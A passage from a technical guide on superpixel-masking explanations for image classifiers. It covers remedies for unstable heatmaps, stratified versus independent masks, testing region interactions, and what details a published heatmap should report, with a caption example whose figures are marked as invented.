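| The runs disagree and more masks are too expensive | Fewer superpixels | Larger regions with larger coefficients |
| The score stays high with everything hidden, or collapses when a little is hidden | Another fill | The responses, and so the target coefficients |
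| The score changes mainly outside k/2 ± √k | Stratified masks without correction | Coefficients average over a wide range of retained counts |
| The user needs the target of independent masks and a view of all retained counts | Stratified masks with correction | Same target as independent masks, smaller effective sample size |

Using fewer superpixels may merge the object with its surroundings, so the new segmentation should still separate the regions that the user wants to compare. Changing the fill replaces one artificial image with another, so it helps to check whether the main regions stay the same under two different fills. If the score drops sharply when only a little of the image is hidden, the user can keep more than half of the superpixels visible instead of changing the fill.

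Stratified sampling with correction is seldom the best way to make a single heatmap, because it usually needs several times as many masks as independent sampling. It is more useful for comparing the corrected and uncorrected fits. If the two sets of coefficients differ by more than their random error, the user should report both.

When the runs agree but R² on new masks stays low, the likely cause is that the model responds to combinations of regions, which none of the remedies in the table is designed to address. Hiding the two or three highest-ranked regions separately and in every combination takes at most seven calls to the model, and the scores describe the combined effect better than another heatmap would.

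A published heatmap should come with enough information for others to repeat it and judge its precision. This includes the segmentation settings and number of superpixels, the fill, the mask distribution and any weights or penalty, and the number of masks and runs. Readers also need the scores of the original and fully hidden images, the range coverage, the agreement between runs, the R² on new masks, and a colour scale with numbers. Without numbers on the scale, a heatmap whose largest coefficient is 0.005 can look as decisive as one whose largest is 0.5.

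A caption can report all of this, as in this example with invented figures: "ResNet50's score for the class hyena is 0.99 for the original image and 0.01 when the image is fully hidden. The image is divided into 50 quickshift superpixels, and hidden ones are filled with black. Each run used 2,000 stratified masks, with no correction or distance weights and no penalty. The colours show the mean of five runs, on a scale of ±0.2. The rank correlation between runs is 0.85. Range coverage is 0.97, and R² on new masks is 0.45, compared with 0.30 from the retained count alone."
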